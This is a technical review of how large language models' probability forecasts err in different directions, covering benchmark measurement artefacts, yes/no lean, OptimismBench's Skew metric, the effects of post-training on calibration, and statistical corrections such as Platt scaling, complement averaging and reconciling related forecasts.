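People show the hard-easy effect too, and much of it may come from how researchers measure it. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed studies in which people chose between two answers and stated their confidence from 50% to 100%. They describe several ways noise alone can produce the effect.

One source of apparent error is the limited range of the confidence scale. Random error can only lower the stated confidence of someone who is rightly certain and raise that of someone who is guessing. Juslin and colleagues estimated that random errors in people's stated confidence had a standard deviation of about 14 points. Their model predicts that such errors would create 6 points of overconfidence when people are guessing and 6 points of underconfidence when they are always right.

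Chance in the outcomes adds to this. If a person's true accuracy and average confidence are both 75% on each of four quizzes, they might by luck get 80% right on two and 70% right on the others. The person then looks underconfident by 5 points on the first two, which look easy, and overconfident by 5 points on the others, which look hard. This happens because measured accuracy determines both how hard a quiz looks and how large the error appears.

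When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own laboratory's data for both problems, the slope of overconfidence against accuracy shrank from −0.63 to −0.20 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

They also found that overconfidence depends on how the questions are chosen. In 95 groups of participants who answered questions chosen by researchers, average confidence was 73% and accuracy was 64%. In 35 groups who answered questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all pairs of large German cities, confidence was again 73% but accuracy was 72%. The researchers had chosen more questions where the answer that seems right is wrong. When the two kinds of set were equally hard, overconfidence was still 10 points on the chosen questions and 5 on the random ones. TruthfulQA is an extreme case of a chosen set because its questions are about misconceptions.

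Noise doesn't explain all of the effect on LifeEval. The life tables give the probabilities directly, so chance in the outcomes has no effect. Random errors in confidence would mostly average out over the many questions with the same radius, except near the ends of the scale. Even there, raising an average from 9.6% to 34.2% would require errors with a standard deviation of about 5 in log-odds, and a single error of that size could turn 9.6% into 94%. The chat models seem to adjust too little for difficulty, which is a real error in their estimates.

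### Two conclusions from the same data

Noise in people's judgments, like noise in a model's forecasts, can look like overconfidence or underconfidence. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies of human judgment and found both in the same data. People looked underconfident when the analysis grouped their judgments by the objective probability, and overconfident when it grouped them by the probability they had stated.

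A small example puts numbers on this. Suppose the evidence supports 10% for 100 events, 50% for another 100 and 90% for a further 100. A forecaster usually states the right figure, but sometimes slips to a neighbouring one:

| Evidence supports | States 10% | States 50% | States 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 90% | 0 | 20 | 80 |

For the events with 90% support, the average forecast is 82%, so the forecaster seems to hedge. But the forecaster gives 90% to 100 events, of which 80 have 90% support and 20 have 50% support. About 82 of those 100 happen, so the forecaster seems overconfident.

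Studies of language models also differ in how they group forecasts. Halawi and colleagues supported their hedging hypothesis with questions on which the human crowd was nearly certain, so they grouped by an outside estimate of the probability. Nel grouped KalshiBench forecasts by the models' own stated confidence and found overconfidence. One noisy forecaster could appear to hedge under the first grouping and be overconfident under the second. The second grouping is the relevant one for correcting a forecast, because the stated probability is all that anyone has when applying the correction.

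### Questions from different sources

Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that its forecasting agent, which mainly uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. Murphy's correction therefore includes a separate constant for each source. These constants correct probabilities that are too high or too low overall, so "overconfident" here probably means too high and "underconfident" too low.

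The DBnomics questions ask whether a French weather station will be warmer on a future date than on the day of the forecast. For these questions, the agent uses a simple statistical method instead of Gemini. The method counts how often, around the same calendar date in past years, the station was warmer than it is on the day of the forecast. The error on DBnomics is therefore that method's error, so the comparison isn't between two kinds of question put to the same language model.

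The weather questions show that a source has no fixed base rate. In the two batches that Murphy used, from late October and early November 2025, 88% of the DBnomics questions resolved "yes", compared with 56% across all of ForecastBench. The 88% seems to count only one date per question. At one station in the first batch, it was warmer a week after the forecast but colder one month and three months after. Raising forecasts for this source because of the one-week results would have made the forecasts for later dates worse.

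Other parts of ForecastBench could make the same model look hedged or overconfident. Murphy's sample includes 20 questions on whether a vaccine for some disease will appear within months and 20 on whether a country's conflict events will increase tenfold. All 40 resolved "no". The sample also includes another 40 questions on whether a share price will rise, which are close to coin flips.

Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that a vaccine will appear and a 60% chance that a share price will rise. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 changes these forecasts to 2% and 67%. If the vaccine was never going to appear, the Brier score for that forecast improves by 0.0095. If the share price is equally likely to rise or not, the expected score for that forecast gets worse by 0.0185. The multiplier therefore improves the average score on a set of such questions if there are more than about two vaccine questions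 for each share-price question, and worsens it otherwise. The √3 multiplier improved o3's averaged forecasts and worsened GPT-5.1's, but the two were tested on different selections of ForecastBench questions, and a different mix could explain part of the contrast.

Scores also differ much more between questions than between systems. Murphy compared 12 versions of the agent on 400 questions, with five runs each. The question accounted for 62.2% of the variation in scores and the version for 2.7%. The rest came from variation between runs and from versions doing better on particular questions. The full system's Brier score ranged from about 0.009 on questions from the prediction market Manifold to 0.254 on questions about share prices, where always answering 50% would have scored slightly better, at 0.25.

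### Topic and model version

Scores also varied by topic in the Polymarket benchmark by Li and colleagues. It has 3,000 questions in nine categories, about half of which resolved after June 2025. Six models received only the question text. On the later questions, the largest difference between any two Claude models in the study's paired comparisons was 0.009, in favour of the older Opus 4.1 over Opus 4.6. Scores differed far more between categories within a single model, with Opus 4.1 scoring 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports.

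Some of that spread is chance. The geopolitics category has only 34 later questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same ones. Among categories with at least 90 questions, the best and worst differed by 0.04 for Sonnet 4.6 and by 0.07 to 0.08 for the other three Claude models. Even these gaps are at least four times the largest difference between versions.

These figures measure accuracy but not the direction of error, and the benchmark doesn't give a base rate for each category. If 15% of the weather questions resolved "yes", a constant forecast of 15% would score 0.128, about the same as Opus 4.1's 0.123. The models may have scored well on weather only because most of the answers were "no".

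A model's raw score can improve because the questions have more lopsided outcomes. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus scored 0.207 on questions that resolved before 2025, which its training data could cover, and 0.193 on later ones (lower is better). But the later outcomes were more lopsided, so the base-rate score also fell, from 0.233 to 0.215, and the model's advantage over the base rate shrank slightly, from 11% to 10%. It was better calibrated on the later questions but worse at distinguishing those that resolved yes from those that resolved no.

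### Making a fair comparison

Reversing questions is a better way to balance a set than discarding some of those that resolved "no". If a researcher asks about every event and, separately, about its opposite, exactly half of the answers are "yes", and the mix of events stays the same. The two versions also separate a lean toward a kind of answer from a mistaken view of the events. With p as the average forecast for the events and r as the average for their opposites,

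lean from wording = (p + r − 1) / 2

lean about the events = (p + 1 − r) / 2 − base rate

For PaLM 2, these give the −7 and +7 points that cancelled each other out in its ordinary forecasts. Wording the opposite questions without "not" prevents misread negation from affecting either figure.

Raw Brier scores from different question sets aren't comparable without a reference. The simplest reference is the score of a constant forecast at the base rate q, which is q(1 − q), calculated separately for each source or topic. No forecaster could have known the base rate exactly in advance, so this is a slightly demanding standard on small sets. Two models being compared should answer the same questions, and the analysis should use the difference in their scores on each question.

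The number of questions needed depends on the size of the lean. For a test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real lean,

n ≈ 8 × Brier score / lean²

because the Brier score is roughly the variance of the gap between forecast and outcome. The table uses a Brier score of 0.19. The last column applies the same rule to a lean from wording, assuming that the sum of the two forecasts has a standard deviation of 20 points across pairs.

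| Lean to detect | Questions with known outcomes | Pairs of opposite questions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 105 | 6 |
| 5 points | 610 | 32 |
| 2 points | 3,800 | 200 |

By this rule, the 31-question sample behind the original claim of acquiescence bias could reliably detect only a lean of about 23 points or more. Nel notes that some KalshiBench categories have one to four questions, and even with four, the lean would have to exceed 60 points to be reliably detected.

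Detecting slope errors also requires large samples. If the forecasts' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, it takes between 100 and 200 questions to detect a slope of √3 and roughly 1,000 to detect a slope of 1.2.

All these numbers are correct only if the questions are independent, and many aren't. Temperatures at Murphy's French weather stations have an average correlation of 0.93, and 19 of the 20 questions in the first batch resolved "yes". If the outcomes are as closely correlated as the temperatures, a researcher learns little more from 20 stations on one date than from one station. Questions about candidates in the same election or about the same war aren't independent either. Researchers should count each group of related questions as one unit when they calculate standard errors, and spread the questions over many dates.

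## What training and architecture contribute

Models still err in different directions when they answer the same questions with the same prompt. The cause could be a model's architecture (the design of its network), its pretraining on large amounts of text, or its post-training. The best evidence comes from comparing models before and after post-training. Post-training can reverse the direction of a model's errors, but it pushes different families of models in opposite directions.

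### Different models on the same questions

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models the same questions about simulated worlds, including cities in an open-source version of SimCity and matches of the strategy game FreeCiv. It ran each world forward 1,000 times from the same starting point, which gave a probability for each event rather than a single outcome.

The error depended partly on the questions. Every model overestimated the chance of events whose true probability was 5% or less. In the city simulator, the models' average forecasts for such events ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true average was 1.5%. On FreeCiv questions with probabilities spread evenly between 5% and 95%, every model's forecasts were too low. On city questions in the same range, some models' forecasts were too high and others' were too low.

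Choosing questions by their true probability helps produce this pattern when forecasts correlate only weakly with that probability, as in FreeCiv, where the correlation was 0.19. But models with higher average forecasts on rare events also tended to have higher averages on the other questions (a rank correlation of 0.94). Each model seems to have its own typical forecast level, and whether that level is too high or too low depends on the questions.

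Differences between models are even larger when they answer "yes" or "no". Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models whether research results would appear by a given month. Some questions described real results. Others described altered versions, for example with an added condition, for which the correct answer was "no".

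| Model | "Yes" to real results | "Yes" to altered results | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18% | 22% | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 23% | −0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 30% | −0.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 51% | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% | +0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 91% | +0.84 |

All six models said "yes" to altered results about as often as to real ones, so their answers mostly reflect a bias toward "yes" or "no". Some altered results may be true, because they were checked only against the original abstract, but that can't explain differences between models that answered the same questions. A model's developer doesn't reliably predict which way it leans, since OpenAI made two of the models that lean toward "no" and one that leans toward "yes".

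As with other yes-or-no answers, a small difference in probability can produce a large difference in these answers. A model's lean toward "yes" or "no" also depends on the form of the question. Llama 3.3 said "yes" to 93% of the real results when given a deadline, which in the published examples is the month of publication. When Wu and colleagues asked it for a date instead, its median answer was four months too late, so its date implied "no" for at least half of the results.

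A model's lean toward "yes" or "no" may have little to do with the content of the question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tests ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas and separates a model's verdict from the word it answers with and the order of the options. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer.

### What OptimismBench measures

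Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for percentages. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as one about a student who has reviewed for an exam but finds some topics unfamiliar. In separate prompts, each model estimated the probability of success ("passes the exam") and of failure ("does not pass the exam"). Their score, in percentage points, is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

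The paper calls fourteen models optimistic, with scores between +4.2 and +16.6, and calls Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) pessimistic.

However, the formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which is the signed discrepancy from the complement test. Swapping the two estimates doesn't change the result. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, and so does one that gives success 40% and failure 70%. Skew therefore measures whether a model tends to give high or low numbers, regardless of which outcome they describe.

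The paper calls some answers pessimistic even when the model considers success far more likely than failure. In the abstract's example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which counts as pessimism because its Skew is −15. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, and the paper calls this pair of answers pessimistic because its Skew is −8.

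Measuring optimism requires converting the failure estimate into a success estimate and averaging the two, as with PaLM 2's reversed questions. Cho and Koshiyama give the separate estimates for six models, from a pilot with five runs, and the last column shows this average:

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Average P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
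| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 gave failure a higher probability than success, by a slightly wider margin than Sonnet 4.6 did, even though their Skew scores label them optimistic and Sonnet pessimistic. Sonnet differs from them in giving lower probabilities to both outcomes. The paper's description of Sonnet as underestimating good outcomes and judging bad ones almost accurately assumes that 50% is the right answer, but the scenarios are invented, so no one knows the right answers.

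Misreading the word "not" can't explain these results. Haiku's probability estimates for success were about 50%, so ignoring "not" in some of the failure questions would have left its Skew near zero.

Half of the Skew is how far each estimate is too high or too low, relative to a pair that adds up to 100%. GPT-5.4's estimates were about 5 points too high and Sonnet's about 4 points too low. PaLM 2's averages for events and their opposites added up to 86%, a Skew of −14, so its estimates were about 7 points too low.

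Leans this small don't determine whether a model's forecasts of real events are too high, because mistaken beliefs about the events can easily outweigh them. Opus 4.6's Skew implies that each estimate is only about 2.5 points too low, yet its forecasts in Liptay and colleagues' benchmark were probably slightly too high overall. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three models, one of them a Claude model, overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on forecasting questions.

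### How stable the lean is

Cho and Koshiyama attribute 35.3% of the variation in Skew to the model, 24.2% to the scenario and 3.7% to its subject area, such as health or business. (An analysis in their appendix gives 38.6%, 20.0% and 1.4%.) They conclude that the bias is mainly a property of the model, which is the largest single factor but explains little more than a third of the variation. Most of the rest comes from differences between scenarios, models' reactions to particular scenarios, and random variation. The researchers may also have raised the model's share by replacing scenarios on which models barely disagreed.

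Language mattered much less than the model. Across 17 models and six languages, the standard deviation was 7.2 points between models and 1.5 points between languages for the same model.

The sign of the Skew also stayed the same with short, standard and long instructions, and at two settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. Describing the person in the scenario as "you" or as a friend changed the Skew by less than 2 points and did not change its sign. Each of these checks covered only a few models.

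In another check, a warning about optimism bias lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by 3.6 points. Cho and Koshiyama say this removes only about a third of its Skew of +10. But Skew adds two estimates, so it would fall by about 7 points if both fell by 3.6. Also, the average before the warning was 49.5%, while a Skew of +10 requires an average of 55%. The published figures therefore don't show how much of the lean remained.

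In the published template, the model gives its probability estimate before its reasons. None of the checks reversed this order, although doing so raised PaLM 2's forecasts.

A larger change to the task did reverse the sign of the Skew. In a small pilot, seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, how strongly they would recommend not taking it. For six of them, the two ratings added up to less than 100. Llama 3.3 70B's Skew went from +13.1 on probabilities to −69.6 on recommendations. The lean therefore isn't a general preference for high numbers, though it may be stable across probability questions.

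### The same model before and after post-training

The 16 models differ in architecture, pretraining and post-training, so comparing them can't show which of these causes the lean. Cho and Koshiyama therefore compared eleven base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their chat versions, which have the same architecture and pretraining.

| Model | Base Skew | Chat Skew | Change | Usable base answers |
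|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | about 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | about 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | at least 91% |
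| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | at least 91% |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | at least 99% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | 11% |

Post-training raised the score in all four Llama pairs and lowered it in all five Qwen pairs. The paper describes this as amplifying optimism in Llama and compressing bias in Qwen, but neither description fits every pair. Three of the four Llama base models had negative scores, so post-training reversed their bias instead of amplifying it. Two of the five Qwen models had scores further from zero after post-training than before.

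The last column matters because the researchers could only use answers in the required format, which base models often fail to follow. For the two larger Llama models, about 40% of the base answers are missing. Cho and Koshiyama report that the missing answers were unrelated to whether the question was about success or failure, but they could still be related to the number the model would have given.

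Missing answers are unlikely to account for the whole change in Skew between the base and chat versions of either Llama model. As a rough calculation, if 60% of Llama-3.1-70B's base answers have a Skew of −3.1, the missing 40% would need a Skew of about +35 to bring the overall figure up to the chat version's +12.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, the missing answers would need a Skew of about +52. Missing answers could easily account for the whole change in Mistral, because 89% of its base answers are missing.

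The pairs within a family aren't independent, because one company post-trained all of them, probably in similar ways, so the nine Llama and Qwen pairs are closer to two observations than to nine. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's post-training rewarded helpfulness while Qwen's gave more weight to truthfulness and robustness, but they haven't tested this. Not all of Qwen's chat models lean low, either, since the two largest in the main comparison scored +9.6 and +11.2.

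Comparing a base model with its chat version also can't show which part of post-training causes a change. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) notes, for a similar comparison of forecasts, that the differences include instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, safety filtering and training on answer formats. That study avoided the formatting problem by having both versions continue a series of numbers instead of filling in a template, but results from such a test may not carry over to probabilities that a model writes in response to a question.

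Training can also change how much the prompt's wording matters. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than the base version. The difference between a base and a chat model could therefore depend on the prompt used to measure it.

### Overconfidence after post-training

The best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. Later work still cites this result. For example, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses it as evidence that instruction tuning and human feedback harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

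Newer open models also become less well calibrated after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. With the same plain prompt, the average ECE, computed from token probabilities, was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the post-trained ones. Switching the post-trained models to the chat format raised it to 0.220. Post-training therefore caused about five sixths of the total increase, and the chat format caused the rest.

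The chat format worsened calibration much more in some models than in others. Llama 3.1 70B's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.057 to 0.109, while Gemma 3 4B's rose from 0.062 to 0.421.

ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. But the probabilities of the four options add up to roughly 100%, and exactly one option is correct, so the probabilities can't be too high on average. They must be either too extreme or too close together. Reliability diagrams in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), also based on MMLU, show that they become too extreme after instruction tuning, whichever dataset the developers used.

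Base models are well calibrated mainly in their token probabilities. Their written percentages were poorly calibrated even before post-training. When the same six base models rated each option with a written percentage, their average ECE was 0.39, and it rose to 0.61 after post-training with the chat format.

One explanation is that some kinds of post-training no longer reward accurate probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the same model after training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and that second version after further training on comparisons between better and worse answers (direct preference optimization). The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

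The loss used in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation appears in the data. Direct preference optimization uses a loss without this property. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 25% on medical exam questions for a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. The loss function can't fully explain overconfidence, though, because the MMLU diagrams also show it after instruction tuning on example answers. Training a model to match the answers in a small instruction dataset may not make its probabilities accurate on other questions.

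In these results, post-training made models more confident on multiple-choice questions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea, proposed for both GPT-4 and o3, that it makes models hedge. It may still cause hedging in event forecasts, where the model writes a probability after considering the evidence, but no before-and-after comparison has yet shown this.

Underconfidence can also exist before post-training, when human feedback can't have caused it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that base models were calibrated on maths problems when they answered immediately, but systematically underconfident when they reasoned first.

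### Pretraining and architecture

Post-training may also bring out tendencies that a model acquired in pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by fine-tuning two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring and framing effects. If the instruction data caused the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have had similar ones.

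Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data. A similar comparison of Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B gave the same result. Random variation between training runs had a smaller effect.

This is compatible with the base-versus-chat results, because swapping datasets tests which instruction data matters, while comparing base and chat models tests whether post-training matters at all. In Itzhak and colleagues' figures for the original models, three biases were close to zero before fine-tuning and mostly much larger afterwards. Two of the three moved in opposite directions in OLMo and T5. Fine-tuning brought out the biases, and the pretrained model seems to have influenced their direction.

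The same could be true of the split between Llama and Qwen. Qwen's post-training might lower estimates only in models pretrained the way Qwen's were, and might raise them in a Llama model. Swapping the two companies' post-training methods would test this. The 32 biases don't include a lean toward high or low probabilities, so such a lean may not depend on the pretrained model in the same way.

The effect of architecture is harder to isolate because OLMo and T5 differ in both pretraining data and design. T5 has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output, while OLMo uses a single network for both. An effect that Itzhak and colleagues attribute to pretraining could therefore come partly from the architecture.

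A model's size seems to affect its Skew even before post-training. Among the Qwen3 base models in Cho and Koshiyama's comparison, Skew was −12.4 at 1.7 billion parameters, +0.4 at 4 billion and +16.1 at both 8 and 14 billion. But these models may also differ in how they were trained, and the pattern among the Llama base models is less regular.

None of these studies isolated the effect of architecture, which would require training two designs on the same text, giving them the same post-training and asking them the same questions. Training can change the direction of error even when the architecture stays the same. The Skew changed sign between the base and chat models in six of the eleven pairs, although in two of those six, one of the scores was within half a point of zero.

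## Correcting estimates when the direction varies

A correction helps only if it matches the error. The four invented forecasters from earlier each give 70% on half their questions and 30% on the other half. Each forecaster's error adds 0.01 to the Brier score, and the table shows how much the error adds after each of four possible corrections. The column headings give the values that replace 70% and 30%.

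| Error | Extremize (80%, 20%) | Move toward 50% (60%, 40%) | Lower all (60%, 20%) | Raise all (80%, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Overconfidence | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Acquiescence | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Negativity | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |

The matching correction removes the error, the opposite one quadruples it, and the other two double it. Choosing a correction at random would double the error on average.

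Multiplying GPT-5.1's log-odds by √3, for example, made its Brier score 1.7% worse. When Yuan and colleagues instead lowered all its probabilities by the same small percentage, the score improved by 1.2%. Its forecasts may therefore have been slightly too high.

### Averaging a question with its opposite

A lean that depends on wording needs no past outcomes to correct. If a model gives p to an event and r to its opposite, the corrected probability is

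corrected p = (p + 1 − r) / 2

The same formula applied to the opposite gives 1 minus this number. A model that adds a constant to every probability adds it to both p and r, and the subtraction cancels it.

For PaLM 2, the two estimates averaged 0.253 and 0.397, so the corrected average is 0.325. The correction makes the forecasts coherent but moves their average away from the 26% of events that happened, because it removes a bias toward low numbers that had been offsetting an overestimate.

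The effect on the Brier score depends on how accurate the two sets of answers are and how much they disagree:

Brier of the average = (B₁ + B₂)/2 − D/4

B₁ and B₂ are the scores for the original and reversed questions, and D is the mean squared gap between the two estimates of the same event. Averaging the two estimates can give a worse score than the original forecasts, though never worse than the midpoint of B₁ and B₂. For PaLM 2, the midpoint is 0.152 and the original score was 0.122, so averaging would have improved on the original only if the two estimates typically differed by more than 34 percentage points.

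In Yuan and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on their opposites, and D was 0.0468. Complement averaging would therefore have scored about 0.1524, slightly worse than using the original answers alone. Asking the original question twice and averaging the answers would have scored about 0.146, judging by the improvement from averaging ten runs. Asking the opposite is better than repeating the original question only if the lean from wording is large and the model handles both wordings about equally well.

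### Fitting the slope and level to past outcomes

Complement averaging leaves slope errors alone, just as the complement test misses them. Correcting them requires outcomes. Murphy used Platt scaling with an extra constant for each source of questions:

corrected p = σ(a × log-odds(p) + b + δ_source)

All sources share a and b, but each has its own δ, which raises or lowers the forecasts for that source. A penalty on the squared δ values keeps them small unless the data clearly support larger ones. This correction suits a forecaster whose errors differ by source, as those of Murphy's agent did.

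The gains were modest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear overall improvement. For the open model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.72 points when the agent could see market prices and by 1.48 when it couldn't. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so higher is better. Adding the constants for each source raised these gains to 0.98 and 1.80, so most of the benefit came from the shared a and b. A gain of 0.98 points would lower a Brier score of 0.09 to about 0.084.

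Even these figures may be optimistic. Murphy fitted the correction to all forecasts except one and tested it on the one left out. But many questions had several resolution dates, so a fit that left out a share price's movement over one month could still include the same share's movement over a week. Murphy warns that the results don't establish how well the correction works on unseen questions.

A correction can fail on new questions for several reasons. One is chance. If the constant b for a source is fitted to 40 independent questions with probabilities near 50%, its standard error is about 0.32 in log-odds, and an error of that size turns 50% into 58%. Another reason is a change in the share of questions that resolve "yes". If that share is 26% among the questions used for fitting and 40% among the new ones, b will be too low by about 0.64, assuming that the additional "yes" questions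 are typical. A forecast that should be 50% becomes 35%.

A new prompt can also make an old correction useless. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. Qwen-32B, for example, was close to certain about events that happened half the time. But with a narrative prompt, which has the model forecast through a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. No multiplier can fix that, because 50% has log-odds of zero. The correction would have to add a b of about +1.4 to the log-odds, which would make Qwen-32B's error worse.

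A fair test therefore fits the correction on earlier questions and applies it to later ones, with the same model, prompt and search tools. All questions about the same event should be on the same side of the split. If there are few past outcomes, penalizing moves of a away from 1 and b away from 0 limits the damage from a bad fit.

### Moving small models' forecasts toward 50%

While the AIA Forecaster's scores improved when its builders moved probabilities away from 50%, *Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* (2025) found that six open models needed the opposite. The models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 families, had 3 to 70 billion parameters. They answered 483 questions from the prediction market Manifold with "yes" or "no", without searching the news, and the forecasts were their token probabilities. The correction was

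corrected p = (1 − λ) × p + λ × 0.5

λ sets how far each forecast moves toward 50%, from 0 (no change) to 1 (every forecast becomes 50%). The best values, chosen on 80% of the questions, ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. Qwen-7B's was 0.97, which turns a forecast of 99% into 51.5%.

Before the correction, the models had Brier scores between 0.327 and 0.445, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. (The main table gives 0.282 for Llama-3.1-8B, but the appendix's 0.342 fits the improvement the paper reports.) After it, they scored between 0.221 and 0.251 on the remaining questions. The correction mostly worked by discarding the forecasts. If a third or fewer of the questions resolved "yes", a constant forecast at the base rate would have done at least as well as any of the six corrected models.

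Overconfidence may not have been the only cause. The prompt's one worked example asked whether AI would surpass humans at chess by 2000 and gave the answer "Yes", which could have pushed every answer toward "yes". Moving forecasts toward 50% reduces the error from such a bias but doesn't remove it, and the formula has no separate term to correct the forecasts' overall level.

The paper mainly tests whether debate among 20 copies of a model improves forecasts. Debate improved Qwen-7B's score by 28%, but after each method's forecasts were adjusted with its best λ, forecasts with and without debate scored about the same. The paper concludes that debate only reduces confidence. The similar scores are weak evidence for this, because any forecasts moved nearly all the way to 50% will score close to 0.25.

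These results don't contradict the AIA Forecaster's. Token probabilities can turn a slight preference into near certainty, whereas the AIA Forecaster averaged written probabilities from agents that had read the news. Swapping the corrections would have made the forecasts less accurate. With a λ of 0.74, the value for Llama-3.1-8B, every forecast lies between 37% and 63%, so even a forecaster who always picked the right side would score at least 0.137, which is worse than the 0.114 that the AIA Forecaster's simple average scored with no correction.

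*Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* is a senior thesis submitted to a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. It appears to be unpublished.

### Reconciling related forecasts

The corrections so far apply the same rule to every forecast or to every forecast from one source. In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues described a method that uses the reasoning behind each forecast to decide which way to move it.

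For every question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related ones, including the opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and stricter or looser versions of the event. GPT-5.1 searches the news and forecasts each question separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads the whole group with GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning, and revises each probability. The researchers trained Qwen on past questions to lower the Brier score, reduce contradictions and stay near the original forecasts, weighting the three goals roughly equally.

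On 1,587 later questions, the method lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375. The squared error on the complement test fell by 89%. The researchers also tested simpler methods and versions of this one with a part removed. The last column combines contradictions between opposites and among sets of alternatives.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
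| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No training penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Simple average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| GPT-5.1 enforcing consistency without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% |

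Just making the forecasts consistent improved accuracy less than a third as much as the full method did. For an event and its opposite, the smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent is complement averaging, and the smallest change has the same weakness in larger groups of forecasts. Yuan and colleagues describe forecasts that give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5, which is impossible. The smallest change sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was correct. The change always reduces the total squared distance from the true probabilities, but it can increase the distance for the question that matters.

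The reasoning can show which forecast to trust. FutureSearch similarly suggests that when Opus 4.6's analysis and final number disagree, the analysis is sometimes better. Without the reasoning, the trained model could still learn from past outcomes which probabilities were usually too high or too low, but it gained only 2.7%, so a fixed statistical correction would probably not have helped GPT-5.1 much more.

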